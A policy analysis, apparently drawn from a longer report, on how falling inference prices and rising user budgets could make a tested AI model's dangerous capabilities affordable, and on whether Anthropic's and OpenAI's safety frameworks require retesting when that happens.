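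There is less evidence about *s* than about *r*. OpenAI reports that the number of tokens its staff used through AI agents grew about 22-fold in the six months before GPT-5.6 came out. This figure comes from a leading AI company using its own models, and the total can grow because more people run agents or because each person runs more of them. It does not show that anyone spends 22 times as much on a single attempt, or indicate what a criminal would pay.

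Growth in tokens is also the wrong quantity to put into the formula, because *A* and its growth, *s*, have to be measured in dollars per attempt. If users run ten times as many tokens per attempt because each token costs a tenth as much, their spending hasn't changed and *s* is 1. Entering *s* = 10 would count the price fall twice and, at *r* = 10, halve the estimated wait.

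## Do larger budgets become routine, and what could keep them expensive?

People don't always spend as much as they can afford. GitHub spent about $120,000 on tokens for one software project in 2026, but the typical company still spends very little per employee. Bills of tens of thousands of dollars are starting to appear for valuable software work that people can check as it progresses, but there is little evidence about other kinds of work. The best results cost more every year, even though the cost of achieving any particular result falls.

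### Subscriptions and default limits

Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, reports that the median company pays $12 for an AI seat (one employee's subscription). At the most advanced companies, agents now propose more code changes than people do. If the $12 is a monthly price, it would buy 1.2 million of Heron's tokens a month, about an eighth of the smaller budget Heron's testers tried.

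Willison observes that heavy users' token use grew about tenfold in six months. That fits the 22-fold growth OpenAI reported among its own staff, though neither figure measures the cost of a single attempt.

A subscription can also hide the cost of an attempt from the person making it. *GitHub Copilot Tokenpocalypse, Bun's Rust Port Hint & Karpathy's Three New Horizons* (2026) describes how a developer, Theo, had a $40-a-month plan for GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. The plan allowed 1,500 messages a month, however much work each one caused. One message started a run of about seven hours that used more than 60 million tokens, above the 50-million cap in AISI's security tests. Theo estimated that 15 messages used $221 of computation and that the full allowance could have used $45,000.

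Willison explains that when a provider charges per message, long agent runs reduce its profit margin. GitHub has since limited tokens per session and per week. Such limits, and the caps of $1 to $10 that Epoch AI describes as common in testing, can keep spending in ordinary use well below what people would pay.

### Three projects with published bills

GitHub spent its $120,000 on rewriting the software that runs Copilot's agents. Coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, but teammates built part of it and reviewed the code, so the token bill leaves out a good deal of paid human time. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.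 *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a more detailed account of costs. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once for 11 days to translate 535,000 lines of code from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The work used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work.

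More than 90% of those tokens were cheap cached ones, so the average price was $2.10 per million. At that rate, a billion-token attempt would cost $2,100 instead of the $10,000 that Heron's testers calculated from a single price. The project used as many tokens as 79 such attempts.

The smallest of the three bills is for vinext, a rebuild of the web framework Next.js. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that one engineer built it in a week with about $1,100 in tokens. The engineer used more than 800 sessions, so the average session cost less than $1.40.

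None of these users risked the whole sum on one attempt. Sumner first tried the method on 3 of 1,448 files, and later ran the translated program through a test suite with over a million checks. Heron's testers ruled out the $10,000 attempt partly because of its 40% chance of failure. But a user who can see that an attempt is going badly can abandon it after $500 instead of spending the full budget. This makes large budgets easier to accept for tasks with visible progress, which probably include breaking into a network step by step.

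Published bills are a biased sample, since companies rarely publicize expensive failures. GitHub sells Copilot, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, so neither is an ordinary customer. But large rewrites seem to be becoming more common. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently rewritten major software or started to, though it doesn't report what they spent.

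### When cheaper AI means a bigger total bill

Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold. Total spending then halves if people use five times as many tokens, and doubles if they use twenty times as many.

In early 2025, Epoch AI argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other things, such as human labor, with AI when AI gets cheaper. As the price of AI falls, its share of all spending rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. More efficient engines, for example, have mostly saved car owners money, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

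The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For most of that time, spending on computing grew faster than the economy, reaching about 1% of US output in 2000. The share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects AI spending to grow for longer if AI can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of US output and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

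Total spending can grow without raising the budget for a single attempt. If a million new customers each spend $12, total spending rises by $12 million, but the affordable budget for one attempt at a task doesn't change. The Epoch AI argument is therefore good evidence that demand for chips will stay high, but only weak evidence for the yearly growth in *A*.

### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

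Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of any given score falls 5- to 10-fold. Both can be true because the best score keeps rising. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

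The table shows how this works over three years if each year's record costs five times what the previous year's cost when new, and the cost of any given result falls tenfold a year.

| | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Cost in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1's best result | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Year 2's best result | Not yet possible | $500 | $50 |
| Year 3's best result | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | $2,500 |

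Someone who will pay $100 can buy the first record immediately, the second after about 8 months and the third after about 17. If the cost of records grows by a factor of *g* each year and prices fall by a factor of *r*, the wait lengthens by ln(*g*)/ln(*r*) years with each year's record. Across the MIT ranges, that is between half a year (*g* = 3, *r* = 10) and 1.8 years (*g* = 18, *r* = 5). People with a fixed budget would then get each capability eventually, but they would progress at between about a third and two thirds of the frontier's pace and so fall further behind it.

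Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rise when the cost of running the benchmark is held constant. Scores rose at about half the usual rate on GPQA Diamond, but at more than 80% of the usual rate on the mathematics and software tests, so a limited budget was much less of a handicap on those tests. In one example from the mathematics test, models costing 10 cents matched the scores of $1 models from three months earlier.

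The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because it is based on seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two tests.

### Ord's case that the burden lasts

Inference costs money at every use, unlike training, which is a one-time cost. Ord argues that this makes recent AI progress more expensive than it looks, because much of it comes from models generating longer outputs.

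Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it was probably built on. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard competition problems, but its lead was 6 points when both models wrote answers of the same length. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which also costs up to 30 times as much. Across three benchmarks, longer outputs accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain.

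This comparison covers one pair of models from one company. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's data to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that 100 times as much inference would give. If so, developers will soon run out of affordable training increases, and further gains will have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

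In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of the time horizons that several models reached at different spending limits. He divided the spending by the length of the task to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 reached $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, about half of which it would fail.

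Ord warns that the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of an older model. Ord still sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as agents take on longer tasks. If so, agents would be able to do a job long before it was economical to use them for it.

### Denain's reply

In a February 2026 response to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that the first users of a new capability may pay a great deal, and that harder tasks often take more steps however well a developer trains the model. But every model in Ord's analysis of agents was among the best available when it came out, so the data can't show how the cost of a capability changes afterwards. Denain estimates that this cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make the high cost of each capability temporary.

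Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes partly from slopes read off two OpenAI charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Developers have probably found more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning since then. In one study, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one.

Ord and Denain disagree less about costs than it seems. Both expect that people would have to wait for a new capability to come down in price. Ord's argument is mainly about buyers who want the best available result, such as a company competing at the frontier, which may face high bills indefinitely. Denain's is about buyers who will accept last year's best result. A criminal who needs one particular skill has no reason to keep buying the newest model once an older or smaller one can do the job, so Denain's argument matters more for capability thresholds.

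### About 3% of what a person would cost

A 2026 analysis of METR's data challenges Ord's hourly rates more directly. Ord divided the most a model could spend on any one task by the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. But a few successes on much longer tasks help raise that length, and the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for them. GPT-5's median cost for completing a task of one to two hours was $1.29, while Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach the same range.

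The analysis instead compared the token cost of tasks each model had completed, close to its time horizon, with what a person would have charged. For recent models, the token cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this share had not risen as models improved. At $120 an hour, a person would charge $240 for a two-hour task that a model could do for around $7. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed progress, since time horizons still doubled about every three months.

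The main weakness of the 3% figure is that it covers only successful runs, and models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the true figure is 6%. Failures can add far more than that, as on the Irregular task, where they raised the cost per success from about $7 to $965.

AI has so far cost a bigger share of the equivalent human wages on large projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* assumes an engineer costs $300,000 a year, so Sumner's three engineers would have cost $900,000. Bun's token bill was about 18% of that. The newsletter also estimates that the software company Sentry spent $2 million to $4 million on a much smaller conversion, of 95,000 lines, which it did by hand in 2021.

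When a model costs 3% as much as a person, a company could spend about 33 times as much on each task before the two cost the same. On a capability curve as steep as Heron's, that extra spending would raise the success rate by about 45 percentage points. Testers could therefore start from what it would cost to have people do the same work when judging whether a budget is realistic. For a crime, even that limit may be too low, because a criminal may not find an expert willing to help at any ordinary wage, or may not trust one to keep quiet.

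### Chip rents in late 2026

Providers must buy or rent chips, so a shortage can raise the cost of inference even while the technology improves. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200 chip rented for $9.52 an hour on November 28, up 4.7% in a week, while the newer B300 rented for $10.85, down 5.7%. Rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose that week.

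These weekly changes are far too noisy to extrapolate. If they continued for a year, a B200 would cost 11 times as much to rent and a B300 one twenty-first as much.

Even the current price is hard to measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rent for an H100 at $3.53 an hour, 29% more than the $2.74 in an index of transactions. An evaluator estimating the cost of running an open-weight Heron should use the transaction price if possible, since advertised rents would overstate the cost.

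In the MIT split, the cost of computing falls by 30% a year. If a lasting shortage instead made chip rents rise by 50% a year, an *r* of 10 would drop to about 4.7, and a tenfold gap would take a year and a half to close instead of one year. Starting from *r* = 5, closing the gap would take 2.7 years instead of 1.4. Shortages of memory or electricity would have much the same effect, because they limit how many chips companies can use. They would also raise the cost of running models already released, including Heron.

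### If providers stop selling below cost

A single price rise has a smaller effect than a lasting change in the trend. If a price jumps by a factor of *k* and then resumes falling at the old rate, an attempt becomes affordable ln(*k*)/ln(*r*) years later than it otherwise would. A doubling adds less than four months at *r* = 10 and about five months at *r* = 5.

Theo used $221 of computation on a $40 plan, a discount of at least 5.5-fold for that month. If GitHub had started charging the full amount, a similar user would have had to wait 9 to 13 months for falling prices to bring the bill back to $40. Most subscribers use much less, so the plan may not have lost money overall. The $221 is also based on providers' token prices, which may include a profit.

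Subscriptions make Heron's test verdict look less reliable. The testers calculated $10,000 from the price per token, but someone with a generous monthly plan might have paid a fraction of that. Ending such discounts would bring the real cost closer to the testers' figure, but not above it. A rise in the token price itself would keep the verdict valid for longer. Open-weight models have less room for such a rise, because hosts already seem to sell them at close to cost.

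### Limits on smaller models

Epoch AI suspects that there is a minimum useful size for an agent. If so, that limit could matter more than any of these price rises, because it would permanently slow the decline in prices. In the extreme case where better software and shorter reasoning also stopped helping, only better chips would still lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar grows 49% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap would take nearly six years to close.

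Nobody knows where that minimum is, and it probably differs between tasks. The brittleness of distilled models is easier to investigate, because a developer can run its own dangerous-capability tests on each new generation of cheap models.

The flat price index of early 2026 doesn't show whether any of this has begun. A chip shortage, higher profit margins or a technical limit could explain it, but so could an ordinary wait between releases of cheap new models.

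## What budgets do current safety rules assume, and when do they require new tests?

Heron's developer released it with ordinary safeguards because a successful attempt cost $10,000. If that cost later fell to $100, Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies probably wouldn't require the developer to reassess the model, at least not directly. Neither policy specifies how much inference a dangerous-capability test must allow or lists a fall in price among the events that require a new assessment. A few of their clauses could still require one, depending on what the developer wrote down at release.

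### Company policies and the laws behind them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on April 15, 2025, sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

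California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). What counts as a violation is still unclear. In the EU, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

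These laws rely on frameworks that developers write, so the wording affects what a regulator can check. A promise to test with 50 million tokens per attempt gives a regulator a specific number to check, unlike a promise to test "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, for a version it has since replaced. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions. The threat of a fine could encourage more vague wording, since it makes a promise harder to break.

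### Whose money should a test match?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the people they worry about mostly by skill, so testers have to work out for themselves how much those people could spend.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not specify a budget for these people. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a program with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top universities.

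If Heron's dangerous skill fell under the higher threshold, its testers could not have dismissed the $10,000 attempt as too expensive, because a team with $2 million could make a hundred such attempts with half its budget. Under the lower threshold, they could argue that a lone graduate wouldn't pay that much, but they would have to choose the spending limit themselves. On RAND's scale, an amateur would have $1,000 for the whole operation.

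OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons follow a similar pattern. The middle tier covers models that could help novices with some relevant training. The top tier covers models that could help experts develop a new threat, or that could do the whole job without human help. OpenAI doesn't say how much any of these people could spend.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's middle tier covers models that substantially help "small organizations" attack on a larger scale. A small organization could be a two-person business or a criminal gang. On RAND's scale, an individual professional has $10,000 for an operation and a crime syndicate has $1 million, so Heron's testers could have assumed a budget for anywhere from one expensive attempt to a hundred.

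OpenAI's top cyber tier doesn't depend on a user. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Read literally, the definition includes a model that needs $1 million of inference per flaw. But OpenAI weighs all the evidence in its final decision, so it might still consider the cost.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area where AISI has the best evidence that larger budgets matter. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills and restricts their use.

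Both companies measure a model's help against what people could do with older technology. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help to novices, and Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for help with new weapons. Because these baselines are fixed, each developer must count all the help its model gives. If developers instead compared each new model with whatever was already on sale, a dangerous skill would stop counting once falling costs let a rival offer it cheaply.

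### A threshold with a cost in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a cost limit. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Presumably, the model could cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces and still cross the threshold.

Suppose those researchers cost $200 million a year, and an AI system could do all their work for $10 billion. The limit would be $1 billion, so the system would be below the threshold only because of its price. If the cost of that work fell tenfold, the system would cross the threshold without becoming any more capable. By the formula for the wait, that would take one year at *r* = 10 and 1.4 years at *r* = 5.

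The factor of five also gives some early warning. If a system costs five times as much as the staff now, it would cost the same as the staff in about eight months at *r* = 10, or in a year at *r* = 5. Anthropic does not give this as its reason for choosing five, and the policy does not require anyone to project costs.

The clause also implies a rough budget for tests. At $120 an hour, a person charges $4,800 for a 40-hour task, so an AI could spend $24,000 on the same task and stay within the limit. That is more than twice the cost of Heron's expensive attempt. The limit applies to the work of the whole staff, so $24,000 is an average, and an AI could spend far more on some tasks if it saved on others. Even so, testing a model on week-long research tasks with a $100 cap could not show whether it was below this threshold.

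A model can also cross the threshold if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause. The July revision clarified that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

People disagree about how to apply this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Even a threshold that mentions cost therefore leaves a lot to judgment. Most of the disagreement here is about how much AI speeds up research.

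### When a developer has to look again

The table compares the current clauses, with the section of each policy in brackets.

| | Anthropic, July 8, 2026 | OpenAI, May 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users considered | People with basic technical backgrounds; teams with millions of dollars (1) | Novices, experts and small organizations (2.4) |
| Inference budget for tests | None named | None named |
| Cost of using the model | Up to five times human cost, for automated research only (1) | Not mentioned |
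| Elapsed time | A new Risk Report every three to six months (3.1) | A decision every six months on updating the Model Report (4) |
| Added training | If it produces a significantly more capable model for release (3.1) | If it materially changes capabilities (4) |
| New tools or uses | Not listed | If integration into OpenAI's systems materially raises risk (4) |
| New evidence | Within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds (3.1) | A serious incident, or other grounds to doubt that the risk is acceptable (4) |
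| Fall in price | Not listed | Not listed |

The two reports in the table serve similar purposes. Anthropic's Risk Report, such as the August edition (*Risk Report*, 2026), covers all the models it sells publicly and some it uses only internally. OpenAI's Model Report covers a single model, and OpenAI's rules for updating the report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

Suppose Heron's price falls from $10 to 50 cents per million tokens, so a billion-token attempt now costs $500. If Heron belonged to Anthropic, the next Risk Report would have to cover it because it is still on sale. The report must include test results and any other considerations relevant to the risk, so Anthropic could discuss the price cut there. But Anthropic doesn't promise to rerun the tests for each report. It could reprint Heron's old result and the old assumption about what people would pay. Readers could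 apply the new price themselves only if Anthropic gave Heron's results in tokens.

If Heron belonged to OpenAI, the company would decide every six months whether to update its Model Report. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. It does not define capability at a given cost, so two readings seem possible. One reviewer could reasonably find no material change, because Heron has the same weights and needs the same number of tokens as before. Another might find one, because what Heron can do for $500 has changed a great deal.

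OpenAI also won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The second criterion refers to an appendix of the EU Code.

The clause on accepting risk is more promising. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It must also update the Model Report if it has good reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Heron's developer could write that the risk is acceptable as long as an attempt costs more than $1,000. A price of 50 cents per million tokens would then break that condition, and the developer would have to assess the risk again. If the justification mentions only a "realistic budget", a price cut could easily go unnoticed.

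This clause deals with falling costs better than any other in either policy. OpenAI's examples of what might require an update are further training, new integrations and serious incidents. Price changes are not among them, so its staff can decide whether to record prices as conditions.

OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it, because prompts and supporting software keep improving. But this leaves open how much more than the measured result people might get, and how soon.

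Lighter tests can fill some of the gaps between full assessments. OpenAI says it may run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. A sharp fall in price could be such a reason, but these tests are optional.

### When a cheaper model does the same work

A successor model is more likely than a price cut to make Heron's skill affordable. Developers normally test new models before release, and these tests should reveal the skill if their budget is large enough. The extra triggers are less useful because they are mostly designed to detect models that are *more* capable.

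Suppose Heron's developer releases a small model that does the dangerous tasks as well as Heron at a twentieth of the cost. Anthropic's rules require a separate risk analysis between Risk Reports when the company releases a model significantly more capable than all those it has already analyzed, or when it finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The small model is no more capable than Heron, so it probably wouldn't require a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would cover it, up to six months later.

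Less extreme versions of this are already common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. The new model was also stronger overall, so Anthropic had other reasons to examine it closely. A cheap model like GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched an older flagship on some tests and fell short on others, would be easier to overlook.

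If the successor comes from a rival, Heron's developer has even less information about it. Anthropic commits to analyzing competitors' models only if it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and if it relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. OpenAI lists outside research and market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments and reviews its full framework at least every 12 months, so the sources or the review could alert it to a cheaper rival. Neither company can make the rival test its model, and a rival with no framework may not test it at all.

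Both policies also omit growth in what users are willing to spend. OpenAI would have to notice it through its market analyses or its monitoring of released models. Anthropic would have to include it among the other relevant considerations in a Risk Report.

### What earlier rules required

Anthropic once had more specific rules. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, specified using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities during testing. It also called for a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic was testing and those that would reach a dangerous level.

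The 1% rule was the closest Anthropic came to naming a test budget. If the percentage referred to training compute, the budget for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $1 million, enough for a hundred of Heron's expensive attempts. The budget would also have grown as training runs grew.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in version 2.0, in October 2024. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tasks. This came closer to accounting for future costs, though testers were estimating ability. Anthropic explained that specific methods could become outdated and that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

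The 2024 version also required Anthropic to repeat a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The compute trigger would have required a new assessment for a larger successor to Heron, but not for a fall in the price of running Heron.

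Until then, the time limit had been three months. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Its most recent tests had been three days late because the teams had used the extra time to get better results from the models.

The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the best. Best-of-N is one of the simplest ways to use a larger inference budget. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. The tests in one area had also not been designed around the sixfold buffer. Anthropic therefore did not always test as its policy required, even though the policy included numbers.

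Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before a complete rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks, but the policy no longer requires testers to match an adversary's effort and no longer has a rule based on a multiple of compute.

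*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, is cautiously favorable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it won't follow in practice, and it values the transparency of Risk Reports. But the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

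Under the rewrite, a report every three to six months gives Anthropic more regular chances to notice a price change than the old trigger based on training compute did. But if the tests behind a report use too small a budget, outsiders have no rule to cite.

### What system cards reveal about test budgets

When a developer releases a model, it describes the model's tests in a system card. Since the policies don't set budgets, these cards are the natural place to look for what testers spent.

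The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, dated September 1, 2026, gives a verdict for each threshold. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not the higher one, and it made the second judgment "with some uncertainty". The summary doesn't give the token or spending limits behind these verdicts, so readers can't calculate how the verdicts would change if inference became ten times cheaper.

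Time was one of the limits for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

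Spending can vary widely under a 16-hour limit. One copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second for 16 hours would produce about 5.8 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output would cost about $230, plus the cost of the text the model read. A team that ran 64 copies at once, as Sumner did when rewriting Bun, could spend nearly $15,000 on output in the same time.

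Either amount is small compared with the millions of dollars available to the team in Anthropic's higher threshold, and that team could also work for months. The exercise may still have been a fair test, because the card attributes much of the weakness to poor judgment, such as overrating how new a small variation was, and more tokens might not fix that. But the exercise used only one time limit, so it can't show whether performance had stopped improving or the teams ran out of time.

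Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold. But he complains that the company hasn't made clear what score would have put the model above that threshold. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Both problems make it harder to say how a larger budget would affect the conclusion.

OpenAI has sometimes avoided such fine distinctions by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

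This approach makes the exact test budget less important for a model near a threshold, because the developer adds safeguards while it is still unsure. It would not have helped with Heron, because Heron's testers were not unsure. They knew that the model had the skill and were sure that nobody relevant would pay for it.

Publishing token limits is clearly practical, at least for automated tests. AISI already does this for its cyber tests.

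### Gemini 3 Deep Think: a larger budget without a new model card

Developers sometimes raise the inference budget themselves. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a way of running its models with more inference, without a separate model card (Google's equivalent of a system card). When critics objected, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that outsiders could probably have built the same thing.

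They might do so by asking the ordinary model a question many times and then having it compare the answers. Changes to the software around a model can greatly affect its performance, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

If Brown is right, the ordinary model's tests should already have used a budget as large as Deep Think's, because users could run the model with that much inference from the day of its release. If they did, a separate card for Deep Think would add little. But if the tests used a much smaller budget, neither the ordinary model's card nor the release of Deep Think would show what the model can do with the extra inference, and Brown's argument would not justify the missing card.

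Google's competitors would handle a similar release differently under their current policies. Anthropic requires an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable "model", but it is unclear whether a more expensive setting for an existing model would count as one. OpenAI would have to update its Model Report if a new use of a model materially increased the risk, and such a setting could count as a new use even if the weights were the same.

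An official setting also reaches people who could not have built their own version, and if it comes with a subscription, they may not pay the full cost of each attempt. Testers who rely on Brown's argument would therefore need to price the same budget in two ways, using the cost per token for skilled users who build their own version and the subscription price for everyone else.

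## Should models be tested again on a schedule?

One remedy for an out-of-date test is to repeat it on a fixed schedule, such as every six months. Heron's developer then wouldn't have to forecast prices or guess how quickly criminals' budgets will grow. Each time, its testers would check what an attempt currently costs and what the relevant people would pay, then rerun the tests with the best tools available.

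Better tools can make a model more capable while its weights and price stay the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) argued that tests for dangerous capabilities should use the best available enhancements of this kind. For example, a test of GPT-6 Astra run before anyone had built software to preserve its reasoning between requests would have missed the large gain it produced on ARC-AGI-3. Testers also cannot rely on a list of releases to know when something has changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked a company's deployed agent and found that its performance also changed at times when the company had recorded no new release.

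A scheduled test must set its budget in money. If testers repeat an old test with the same token cap, they will probably get the same result, even if users can now afford ten times as many tokens.

### How much a schedule can miss

If the cost of running a model falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same money buys *r*ᵀ times as many tokens after *T* years. That is *T* × log₂(*r*) doublings of the budget. If each doubling adds *s* percentage points to the success rate, the rise between two tests is

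points missed = *s* × *T* × log₂(*r*).

(In the formula for growing budgets, *s* stood for the yearly growth in spending. Here it is the slope of the capability curve.)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or 4.64 doublings, so the gain of 25 percentage points averages about 5.4 points per doubling. At *r* = 10, the affordable token budget doubles 1.66 times in half a year, so testing every six months could miss a gain of about 9 points.

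That *r* must be based on the cost of running the tested model itself. The published factors of 5 to 13 mostly reflect newer models replacing older ones, and testing Heron again can't show what its successors can do. The table applies AISI's illustration to four rates.

| How the tested model's cost falls | *r* | Missed in 3 months | Missed in 6 months | Missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List prices of models already on sale (Zhu) | 1.07 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
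| Better chips only (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Better chips, and serving software that doubles in speed | 3 | 2.1 points | 4.3 points | 8.5 points |
| A tenfold fall each year | 10 | 4.5 points | 8.9 points | 17.9 points |

For a closed model whose price hardly moves, a yearly test would therefore miss very little of the effect of price. The second and third rows apply more to open-weight models, whose users can rent newer chips and install faster software themselves. If users also double what they spend each year, *r* doubles in the formula and the 9 points become nearly 12.

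How much a schedule could miss depends as much on the slope of the score curve as on the rate *r*. Heron's curve rises 30 points per tenfold increase in budget, so at *r* = 10 a six-month schedule could miss 15 points. On HealthBench, where scores levelled off early, it would miss almost nothing. The formula may also overstate the gain for older models, the ones testers would retest. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

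A developer can also use the formula to choose the interval between tests. Suppose the threshold is 35%, and the model scores 30% with the 50 million tokens the developer can afford. At *r* = 10, if the curve stays straight, the model crosses the threshold after about 3.4 months. A developer testing every six months would find this out more than two and a half months late.

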